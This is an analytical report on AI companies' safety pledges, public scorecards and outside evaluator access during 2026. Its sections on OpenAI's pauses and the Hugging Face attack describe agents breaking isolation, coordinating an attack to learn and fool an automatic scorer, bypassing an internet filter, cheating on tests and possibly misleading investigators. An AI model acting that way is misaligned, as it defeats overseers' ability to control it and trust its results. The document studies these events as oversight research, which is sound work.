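By 2026 Karnofsky thought the old policy was also creating bad incentives. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that within two years its models would reach levels that seemed to call for protection against state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without pausing, perhaps for years. A company in that position has a strong reason to decide that its model hasn't quite reached the threshold, which is close to what the theory of decoupling predicts.

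Many readers were unconvinced. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic wrote that a company hasn't committed to anything "if you can simply change the commitment any time", and recalled more than a dozen times when Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding. Another said that people had made career decisions because of the promise to pause. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who promised what to whom, but he concedes in his post that it was easy to get the impression of a binding promise and that Anthropic was responsible for this. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi credits the old policy with real achievements but complains that Anthropic changed its requirements "somewhat when inconvenient".

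I think the product analogy fits only some parts of a framework. A test for biological knowledge is a technical guess, and a company that learns the test is poor should replace it. But a promise to stop is meant to bind the company later, when stopping is expensive and its leaders would rather not. If they can revise the promise then, it offers little protection in the case it was written for.

Williams and Freund still prefer the honest revision. As they see it, Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it and explained why. They doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they think the escape clause would have tempted it to understate how much risk it was adding. They like the new reports, in which Anthropic must assess the overall risk from its models, including some it uses only internally. But they think dropping the pledge makes Anthropic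 more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking a famous promise would have caused a scandal and publishing a worrying report probably won't. They suggest that Anthropic could have offered more in exchange, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals.

Some later revisions have made the policy stricter. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports, and the reviewers need the Trust's approval. In the same month, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. This clarification doesn't make the policy stricter, because any company is free to pause.

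Going by the text, I don't think Anthropic broke its promise, because it revised the promise before it came due and had always openly kept the power to do so. But Anthropic also promised in Seoul not to build a model whose risks it can't keep below its thresholds, and it can't revise that promise alone. Anthropic could reply that companies could choose their own thresholds under the Seoul agreement, and that it may choose ones that take its rivals into account. If so, it hasn't broken the Seoul promise either, but it's hard to say what that promise now forbids.

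### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

Even after companies weakened their safety commitments, OpenAI halted work for safety several times between August and September 2026 and gave up a planned release, which must have been costly in such a competitive market. The reason seems to vary from case to case, and may be an earlier promise, something going wrong, or outside pressure.

A prior commitment best explains the first pause. On 7 August OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level, and it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stronger controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for a Critical model even during development, so the pause is consistent with keeping that promise. But OpenAI may also have been responding to its finding on 20 July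 that its own agents had probably carried out the attack on Hugging Face.

That attack is the most likely cause of the next pause. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* that it stopped one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. A company might well take a two-week break to investigate an accident, even though a framework that ties safeguards to what a model can do doesn't call for one.

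September's pause was also a reaction to something OpenAI's agents had already done. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that on 20 September an agent in training got around a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier cases in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in its additional safeguards, which left the decision with the company.

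The abandoned release is the hardest to explain. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that OpenAI dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits. This may have been a safety decision, or it may have been ordinary quality control, since few businesses would pay for an agent that ignores its instructions. Outside pressure may also have contributed, because a US senator had opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack earlier that month. That pressure is hard to separate from the incidents themselves, since the attack led to the inquiry.

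I think incidents explain more of OpenAI's restraint than its written commitments do. Almost any company whose software had attacked another business would stop to find out why, even without a safety framework. The framework may still have helped, for example by giving staff the monitoring tools to notice a problem or the standing to demand a pause. OpenAI could show how much the framework mattered by publishing what its Safety Advisory Group recommended before each decision and when it did so.

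Pause pledges were supposed to take effect before anything went wrong. Stopping after an accident is responsible, but it only helps if the first accident is small enough to learn from. The attack on Hugging Face was small enough, but the frameworks are mainly meant to prevent accidents that are too large to learn from.

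## What do public scorecards of AI companies measure?

Few customers or officials have time to read a dozen safety frameworks and track every revision, so several organisations do it for them and publish the result as a letter, a percentage or a rank. The Future of Life Institute grades a company's safety practices as a whole. The non-profit SaferAI scores the wording of safety frameworks, and a team centred on Stanford University scores how much companies disclose about their models. Because these scorecards measure different things, a company can do well on one and badly on another without either score being wrong.

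### How the AI Safety Index produces a grade

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute published the fourth edition of its AI Safety Index, which grades nine companies. Its staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six domains. Each indicator covers one practice or outcome.

| Domain | Indicators | Example of an indicator | Best grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Whether independent experts test a model before release | C+ |
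| Current harms | 9 | How the company responds to serious incidents | B- |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | Whether measurable thresholds trigger specific responses | B- |
| Existential safety | 4 | Whether the company has a credible plan for controlling far more capable AI | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Whether staff feel able to report safety concerns | B |
| Information sharing | 10 | Whether the company publishes the standing instructions it gives its models | B+ |

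Most of the evidence came from company documents, news reports and standard safety tests. The institute also emailed the companies a 35-question survey, with nearly half the questions about whistleblowing. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered it, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

Seven outside experts then graded the companies, each in the domains they knew about. They used written standards that didn't depend on rival companies' performance, and they decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the letter grades to numbers, averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, and then averaged the six domain scores.

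### The gap between a C and a C+

The Future of Life Institute grades companies on the American scale, where a C is worth 2.0, a C+ 2.3 and a B- 2.7. It gives each company the highest grade whose value its score reaches. Anthropic had the highest score, 2.66, and got a C+. OpenAI scored 2.28, 0.02 short of a C+, and got a C. One line of the full report calls OpenAI's score a C+, but the tables in that report and in the institute's two-page summary give a C.

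If the institute had instead rounded each score to the nearest letter grade, six of the nine companies would have moved up a step on the same evidence and opinions. Anthropic would have received a B-, OpenAI a C+, and xAI and DeepSeek would not have failed.

The Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI a score of 2.31 and a grade of C+ in the previous edition, from December 2025. OpenAI's score then fell by 0.03, which was enough to lower its grade. Google DeepMind's score fell more than twice as much, from 2.08 to 2.01, but its grade remained a C.

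A fall of 0.03 can't show that OpenAI became less careful. Between the two editions, two reviewers left the panel and one joined, and the institute added indicators on serious incidents and military use. Individual opinions can also change the grade. If four reviewers graded OpenAI in one domain and two of them had each marked it one step (0.3) higher, its domain score would have risen by 0.15 and its overall score by 0.025, enough for a C+.

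Larger score changes are harder to attribute to a change of reviewers. xAI dropped from 1.17 to 0.65, while Meta rose from 1.10 to 1.32 and from sixth place to fourth. But a company can rise in rank even as its grade falls. OpenAI took the lead in risk assessment in July although its grade had fallen from a B to a C+, because Anthropic's had fallen by the same amount. Either both companies' testing got worse, or the reviewers expected more of them than seven months earlier.

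### Scoring the wording of safety frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI looked only at the frameworks. They scored 12 of them on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company states the most risk it will accept in each area, for instance as a number of deaths from a biological attack. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it never addresses, 25% if it addresses it partially, and 100% only if its treatment is exemplary, with firm wording such as "we will" scoring higher than "we may consider".

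The criteria give equal weight to identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. Anthropic scored 26%, 21%, 41% and 49%, in that order, for an overall score of 34%. OpenAI scored 33% overall, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. No company scored above 10% on looking for kinds of danger that nobody has identified yet.

These marks are low partly because the standard is demanding, and Stelling and colleagues accept that a young field may naturally fall short of it. So they also calculated what a company would score if it copied the highest-scoring company's practice on each criterion. Suppose one company scores 75% on one criterion and 0% on another, while a second company scores 10% and 50%. Their averages are 37.5% and 30%, but a company that copied the better practice on each criterion would average 62.5%. Across all 65 criteria, the same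 calculation gives 54%, three times the median.

That figure helps rebut the excuse that better commitments are impractical, since some company has already put each of them in writing. It doesn't show that one company could carry out all of them together, or that a framework scoring 54% would be safe. The combined best practices score 75% on governance, against a median of 20%, so most companies could improve a great deal by copying others. They score only 39% on analysing risk, so the industry would have to develop better practices there.

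A weakness of this method is that a company earns marks for promises whether or not it keeps them. xAI's framework committed the company to sharing test results, but it released Grok 4 without the document in which developers normally report them. A useless promise can also score well. For example, a company might define a clear threshold but set it so high that a dangerous model would never reach it.

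Stelling and colleagues acknowledge both problems but defend scoring documents. They argue that outsiders should be able to examine a company's plans before a danger arises, so a company that keeps good practices to itself deserves a low mark. That is a fair reason to penalise a vague framework, but not to treat Anthropic's 34% as a measurement of how safely it operates.

SaferAI also helped the technology company G42 write one of the frameworks it scored. G42's framework came third with 24%, ahead of those from Meta, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. A company advised by the people who set the criteria will probably do well on them, even if the scoring is fair. Stelling and colleagues disclose the connection and publish their reasoning for all 780 scores, so a sceptic can rescore G42.

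The scores also go out of date quickly. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) covered an earlier round of SaferAI ratings in July 2025, and the Future of Life Institute notes that SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026. The 34% score applies to the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which contained a firmer promise to pause than the policy now in force.

### Scoring what companies disclose

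*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on what they reveal about their most important foundation model, a large, general-purpose model on which others build products. Of its 100 indicators, 34 cover what went into the model, such as data and computing power; 30 cover the model itself, including its risks and how the developer tested it; and 36 cover what happens once people are using it. The developers averaged 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each.

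A developer earns credit for publishing information even when the information is unflattering, so IBM's score of 95 doesn't mean that its models are safe. A company that reports very high energy use, for example, still gets the point for energy use. Several indicators have little to do with safety, such as the one on which businesses use a model most. Others would help an evaluator a lot, such as the one on how a company divides its computing power among the teams building a model. Figures like these could have settled much of the argument over OpenAI's 20% pledge.

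The average score on Stanford CRFM's transparency index rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) replaced many indicators, made several harder to satisfy and added companies, so the fall alone doesn't show that companies became much more secretive. Without the newcomers xAI and Midjourney, the 2025 average would have been about 45.5, so they explain less than half of the fall.

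Most companies that the team had scored before also lost points. OpenAI lost 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Tougher questions could account for part of the decline. The clearest evidence of real backsliding is a company no longer publishing information it once disclosed. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions for its model in 2024 but none of them in 2025, although it still had one of the three highest scores.

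Developers disclose less about AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user, such as browsing websites or making purchases. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 widely used agents in six categories, including evaluation and safety. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that developers of 25 of these agents disclose no internal safety results, and that 23 agents have no published data from third-party testing. Only four have their own formal safety document.

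Leon Staufer, who led the work, thinks testing the underlying model isn't enough, because an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, its memory and the policies it follows. A chatbot that misreads a malicious web page gives a bad answer, but an agent that does so could spend the user's money if it has access to their accounts. Developers publish far more about what their agents can do than about the risks, which Staufer calls "a weaker form of safety washing".

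Some of the 25 agents may have been through extensive internal testing, but a customer choosing between them would have no way to know which.

### Where the rankings differ

The three scorecards' results are mixed. The transparency researchers sorted companies into top, middle and bottom groups, with average scores of 78, 36 and 15.

| Company | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | SaferAI's framework score | Transparency index, 2025 |
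|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | 34% | Middle group |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | 33% | Middle group |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | 20% | Middle group (as Google) |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | 21% | Middle group |
| xAI | F (0.65) | 16% | Bottom group (14) |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | No framework | Middle group |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | No framework | Bottom group |
| IBM | Not graded | Not scored | Top group (95) |

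DeepSeek has a failing grade for safety but is in the same transparency group as Anthropic. These results are compatible because a company can publish a lot of technical detail about a model without having a plan for its dangers. Readers need the transparency index to find out what data went into a model, but they will learn little about catastrophic risk from a transparency score alone.

Anthropic and OpenAI lead in both the AI Safety Index and SaferAI's study, but the two results aren't fully independent. The index's safety-frameworks domain used SaferAI's indicators and drew on evidence SaferAI supplied. If SaferAI had overlooked an important feature of a good framework, the index's reviewers could easily have overlooked it too.

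The institute replies that its own reviewers did all the grading. The results support this, since the reviewers rated Google DeepMind's framework above Meta's (C against C-), while SaferAI put Meta narrowly ahead. SaferAI's criteria also shape only one of the six domains, so their influence is limited. Still, agreement between these two evaluators is somewhat weaker evidence than agreement between two fully independent ones.

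Meta's ranking depends heavily on which evidence a scorecard counts. Stelling and colleagues compare their results with those of AI Lab Watch, another public tracker, which gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Meta did better in their study because its framework makes more explicit commitments on modelling threats and monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind's relies more on discretionary wording. Meta does less well on published safety research, which some trackers also count.

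### What scorecards can't see

Like the study of the White House commitments, a scorecard based on disclosures can't distinguish a company that keeps its safety work private from one that does none. The Future of Life Institute admits this and says it has to assume that companies' official reports are true. It excluded spending on model weight security from its index because companies rarely disclose it.

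The AI Safety Index includes some evidence that companies don't control. Four of its indicators are safety benchmarks developed outside the companies, and its reviewers also considered lawsuits and press investigations. xAI failed the current-harms domain after reports that people had used Grok to generate sexual images of minors on a large scale. An accident that stayed inside a company wouldn't count against it, so the index's evidence of conduct consists mostly of failures that became public.

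The institute treats benchmarks as a minimum standard because a model can pass them and still contribute to harms they don't cover, such as a user's self-harm. Alibaba Cloud got a D- overall, which doesn't show the difference between its C- for current harms and its F for risk assessment. Its model did reasonably well on benchmarks run by outsiders, better than the reviewers had expected, but the company offered little evidence that it had looked for dangerous capabilities itself.

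For this reason, businesses shouldn't use the grades to choose the safest model. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) suggests reading the index as a benchmark of how suppliers govern themselves. A bank could reasonably ask a supplier with an F why it has no safety framework, but the bank would still have to test the product it planned to buy.

### Who decides what matters

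Reviewers for the AI Safety Index can agree on the facts about a company but grade it differently because they weigh those facts differently. Suppose a company has a good whistleblowing policy, worth a 3.0, but a record of punishing people who use it, worth 0. A reviewer who gives the policy three-quarters of the weight would arrive at 2.25, a C, while one who gives the record three-quarters would arrive at 0.75, a D-. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether the reviewers agreed on a middling grade or were sharply divided.

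The Future of Life Institute says it wants experts to emphasise what they consider most critical, and it admits that this makes the grading less consistent. SaferAI instead fixed its weights in advance, which makes its scores easier to reproduce, but the weights are still SaferAI's opinion about what matters. It would help if the institute published the range of grades in each domain without naming the reviewers.

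The structure of the index also reflects a judgement about importance. Existential safety has four indicators and information sharing has ten, yet each domain makes up a sixth of the overall score. Existential safety lowers every company's overall score. Anthropic got a D+ in it but averages about 2.9 across the other five domains, which would earn a B-. The institute gives the subject its own domain because prominent researchers consider planning for extreme risks urgent, though the leading governance frameworks don't explicitly address it. The overall grades will seem too harsh to readers who think such risks are remote and too lenient to those who think they outweigh everything else.

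One of the ten information-sharing indicators records whether a company completed the institute's own survey. If a reviewer weighted all ten equally, the difference between an A and an F on that indicator would change the domain score by 0.4 and the overall score by about 0.07. That is more than twice the drop that took OpenAI below a C+, but OpenAI's drop had a different cause, since it answered the survey both times. Answering can also help a company on other indicators, because the survey asks about things that aren't public. Google DeepMind and Meta used it to share details of their whistleblowing policies.

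Counting survey responses is defensible, since answering a critic's awkward questions is more open than ignoring them. But a company might refuse because it distrusts the institute, which campaigns on AI risk, and still answer a regulator fully. A more doubtful indicator in the same domain is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. This records a policy position, and a company could oppose the ban while being completely open about its models.

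On the transparency index, too, Wan and colleagues found that companies scored considerably higher if they prepared their own reports and engaged more with the team. The team had to gather the information itself for six of the 13 companies, including Anthropic, and may have missed things that company staff could have pointed out. A low score can therefore mean that a company is secretive, that it didn't take part, or both. One of the researchers, Kevin Klyman, took a job at Google in October 2025. Wan and colleagues disclose this and report that the scores were final before he started and that a colleague independently reviewed his work.

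### Do companies change because of scorecards?

The best evidence that scorecards lead companies to disclose more comes from the 2024 edition of the transparency index. The researchers asked companies to submit reports, and 14 did. Every company also scored in 2023 disclosed something new, and companies published new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. Writer, AI21 Labs and Aleph Alpha earned about half their points from such disclosures. The companies made these disclosures in reports written for the index, which is much stronger evidence that the index caused them than if they had merely happened in the same year.

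Some of the new information was modest, such as a statement that a company had used no human workers to create its training data. The effect also seems to have worn off for some companies. AI21 Labs, for example, later disclosed nothing about energy and emissions. Wan and colleagues noticed that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ended up in the exact middle of the 2025 ranking. They attribute this to large companies wanting to avoid an embarrassing score but gaining little from an excellent one. If they're right, a scorecard can push the lowest-scoring companies to improve without giving the others much reason to do so.

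The evidence that the AI Safety Index changes companies' behavior is weaker. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute urged Meta to complete its survey, and Meta did so for the next edition. The institute also reported that Anthropic had promised to publish its whistleblowing policy, and Anthropic had published it by July. But Anthropic made the promise before the December edition came out, and Meta's attitude to AI risk shifted after a change of leadership, so the index may not have caused either company to act. xAI stopped answering the survey, and the leading companies weakened their pause pledges despite the bad publicity.

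Companies might also raise their scores by making only the easiest changes, leaving their most consequential decisions as they were. On its website, the Future of Life Institute lists changes that would raise each company's future grade "with relatively modest effort". Some are modest, such as publishing a whistleblowing policy, but others, such as Anthropic restoring its promise to pause, could make a company fall behind its competitors.

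Researchers could test whether a scorecard influences companies by comparing how often they adopt practices its publisher recommended with how often they adopt similar practices it didn't. Suppose that within a year companies adopted 8 of 20 recommended practices and 7 of 20 comparable practices that nobody had recommended. That would suggest the scorecard had little effect, because the two rates are almost the same. If companies had adopted only 2 of the 20 practices that nobody had recommended, the scorecard would look much more effective.

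Scorecards can also influence companies through the law. Wan and colleagues say that the 2023 edition of their index contributed to the transparency requirements of the European Union's AI Act and to a bill in the US Congress. If this account of their own influence is correct, the index helped shape disclosure rules that are binding in Europe, even on the many companies that felt free to ignore the index.

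## What are outside evaluators allowed to see and publish?

Scorecards depend mostly on what companies choose to publish, so they can't reveal that a company ran a test badly or ignored the result. An evaluator has to see private material to find that out. The company decides how much to show, usually under a contract that also limits what the evaluator can publish.

### Four levels of access

Anyone can use a company's public documents to check whether a framework contains a threshold, whether the company has changed the wording, and whether its argument that a model is safe holds together. In May 2026, for instance, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that its models carried very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR, which also had some unpublished material, concluded that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support the claim. This conclusion doesn't imply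 that the risk was high.

Evaluators with access to a finished model can test what it can do. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI provided the final version and its raw chain of thought, the working the model writes out before it answers. The results were hard to interpret because METR caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same set-up. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's account before it could be published.

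Even a clean test result can be misleading. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, warns that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may behave better as a result. Evaluators also cannot tell from testing a finished model how it came to behave as it does.

Evaluators need training checkpoints and records to work out when a model developed a bad habit and whether the company's own methods encouraged it. Checkpoints are copies of the model saved at different points during training, and the records show what the training rewarded. In September 2026 Apollo Research argued that testing final models could not have caught the behaviour behind that summer's attack on Hugging Face, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. An evaluator could protect the company's methods by reviewing sensitive records and reporting only the conclusion, but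 readers would then have to trust the evaluator's judgement instead of the company's.

Staff and internal messages are the best evidence of what a company knew and why it acted. If a company released a model after a worrying test, the records might show the result but not who had seen it, whether anyone objected, or who overruled them, and a compliance review may depend on those details.

Not every evaluation needs all four levels. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) distinguishes checking how a company carried out its own tests from testing a model with independent methods. Checking the company's tests requires its records, but an evaluator can often run independent tests with only the model.

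Deeper access also exposes more of both the company's and the evaluators' secrets. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that evaluators have to protect their test questions. A company that saw the questions could train its model to answer them, and the test would stop measuring anything useful.

### The attack on Hugging Face

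In July 2026 OpenAI set tens of thousands of AI agents to work on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking exercises. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages and roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many agents had exercises that were impossible to complete as instructed. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

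Two of the three investigators worked for METR and the third for Redwood Research, another safety non-profit. METR had just called for reviews of this kind. The Decoder reported that METR wanted companies to log cases of agents misbehaving and, ideally, to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones.

On 29 July OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions. Six covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the exercises had contributed to the bad behaviour.

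The agreement left out several questions that METR had earlier proposed for such investigations, including how the behaviour arose in training and whether it belonged to a wider pattern. It also excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the break-in went, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate. Those last questions probably matter most to a business deciding whether to rely on OpenAI.

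The investigators originally had two days on site. OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts that it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. Each transcript recorded what one agent did and how it reasoned. After the investigators pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice, for two days each time. By the last visit, in mid-August, they had about 1,300 transcripts, which they estimated covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board.

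Wijk and colleagues write that the later visits substantially deepened their understanding and led them to revise the report. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting them back, but the original plan didn't require it to. If the visits had ended after two days, the public would have a less detailed and probably less accurate account, and readers might not have known what was missing.

The investigators also couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, though they spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. They couldn't question the main model involved, which OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use either. The three investigators had far too much material to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They found several mistakes in this analysis and write that they can't rule out that the model deliberately misled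 them.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. The investigators could describe the terms of their work and state whether OpenAI had removed anything important to their conclusions. OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the rest.

They also changed some of the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. In a footnote, they say they worried that their work might discourage companies from calling in outsiders after serious incidents, and that this worry affected their judgement as they drafted and edited the report. They stand by their conclusions. Few evaluators would be so open about this kind of pressure, but any evaluator would face it as long as companies can refuse access.

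OpenAI published a 37-page account on the same day as the investigators' 91-page report, according to Fortune (2026). The investigators hadn't seen OpenAI's account beforehand, and checking it was outside their remit. Their report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but not of whether OpenAI's statements about itself are accurate.

### What the companies promised in September

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for evaluators to work inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to allowing it. Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day, with what he called "employee-like access". Both companies also made promises about publication. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence", according to Reuters.

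The meaning of employee-like access is unclear because employees can't see everything either. An engineer may have no access to the code for an unreleased model, and a new recruit sees less than a head of research. METR suggested a more useful standard in October, writing that outsiders should ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have" (quoted in Mother Jones). Under this standard, someone studying training would see the training code but wouldn't need the company's customer contracts.

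Reuters notes that independent evaluation was one of four safety measures in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that President Trump and leading AI executives signed in late September. The accord didn't say how the evaluations should work. Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator before the two had agreed on what Faculty could see. More than 200 researchers signed a letter setting out minimum conditions for independent evaluation.

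### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired the safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigators.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he added that OpenAI gave him no details and put nothing in writing, and that "talking to METR was my job". He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to follow what its agents were thinking. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside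 safety organisations. He understood this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied.

On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership. They worried that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly, and they urged OpenAI to keep its promise on outside evaluators. Korbak also worried that the company would use the affair as a pretext to pull back from METR.

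OpenAI says the researchers broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. Its research leaders wrote, in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that an internal investigation had found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter". They denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns, and said OpenAI was finalising contracts with outside assessors. They didn't describe the breach, because OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private and they expected a public exchange to resolve nothing.

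Korbak and Balesni both said OpenAI had objected to their contact with outside safety groups. OpenAI said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside firm, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report described by Mowshowitz (who blogs as thezvi) in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. This implies that such sharing was also part of OpenAI's complaint. The two sides disagree about whether the researchers broke a rule, and about whether OpenAI would have fired them for it if they hadn't also been critics.

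The public evidence doesn't settle either question. An employer can have good reasons not to discuss a dismissal, but it could also use privacy to hide a weak case. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, one of the groups the letter addressed, could examine the evidence and announce whether that evidence supported the dismissals, without revealing any secrets.

Even if OpenAI was right, the dismissals may make evaluators' work harder. Evaluators rely on employees to tell them which records exist and which results look odd. Employees who aren't sure what they can safely share have reason to answer only the questions they are asked. Clear written rules about what staff can tell an evaluator, with protection for anyone who follows them in good faith, would reduce this problem.

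### Who controls the report?

The companies were negotiating with evaluators about publication during the dispute over the dismissals. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, a few weeks after promising the opposite. By 8 October, Anthropic's position with some evaluators seemed to have softened.

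Both companies disputed parts of this. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. But it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms until they had established a working relationship. This gives Anthropic the most control over new evaluators, who have little experience of standing up to it. OpenAI said that it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports, that its standard practice was to remove confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

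The companies worried that evaluators might pass their secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Some of this is reasonable, since a training method that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop could be worth a great deal to a competitor. But the same method may also be what makes a model dangerous, in which case the company can't keep the method secret without also hiding the danger.

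Evaluators had already worked under different publication terms. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher each from METR and Redwood did a pilot review of OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI staff accompanied them on site and that they used OpenAI devices, which never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary in October. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the researchers couldn't independently disclose any redactions, so readers couldn't tell whether it was complete. The report on the Hugging Face attack had better terms because its readers at least knew when something important was missing.

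METR got similar rights for a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, but Anthropic could still withhold evidence. METR writes in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect information that could help other developers. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

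METR says much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers can't tell whether other experts would have reached its conclusion from the same material. One remedy would be to let a second evaluator see the full evidence and publish only whether it agreed with METR. Few additional people would learn the company's secrets, and the public would no longer depend on one organisation's judgement.

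### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, the same week California sued it over safety. The terms of the agreements differ a good deal, but depending on the assessment, the evaluators can see model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to some of the staff responsible.

| Evaluator | Subject | Length | Access to staff | Publication |
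|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months, with a team of six | Employees OpenAI has approved; Apollo can ask for others | Two reports, after redactions |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second study, of monitoring, is planned | No fixed length reported | Subject to "agreed access" | Findings, after redactions |
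| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own tests of whether trained models behave as intended | No fixed length reported | Researchers OpenAI has approved | Findings, after redactions |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training, to find and fix problems | No fixed length reported | "Deep access" to models and systems; terms for staff unclear | Lessons and findings, though mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

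METR seems to have the most freedom over its methods. It can set its own priorities and design its own experiments, but only for one training run and within the access and resources it has agreed with OpenAI. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this assessment is "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed. Finding no problems in one run wouldn't rule out problems in the company's other models.

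The published terms are most detailed for Apollo. OpenAI can withhold information from it for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. If OpenAI has confidential evidence removed from a report, Apollo can explain how the removal affects its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. The researchers in the summer pilot couldn't do this.

Apollo's terms for conversations with staff are more restrictive. According to the announcement quoted by thezvi, Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer told Apollo that OpenAI had skipped a planned test, Apollo could look for proof in the testing records. If it found none, it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the claim. OpenAI could refuse, and Apollo could then report the refusal and explain how that limited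 its conclusions.

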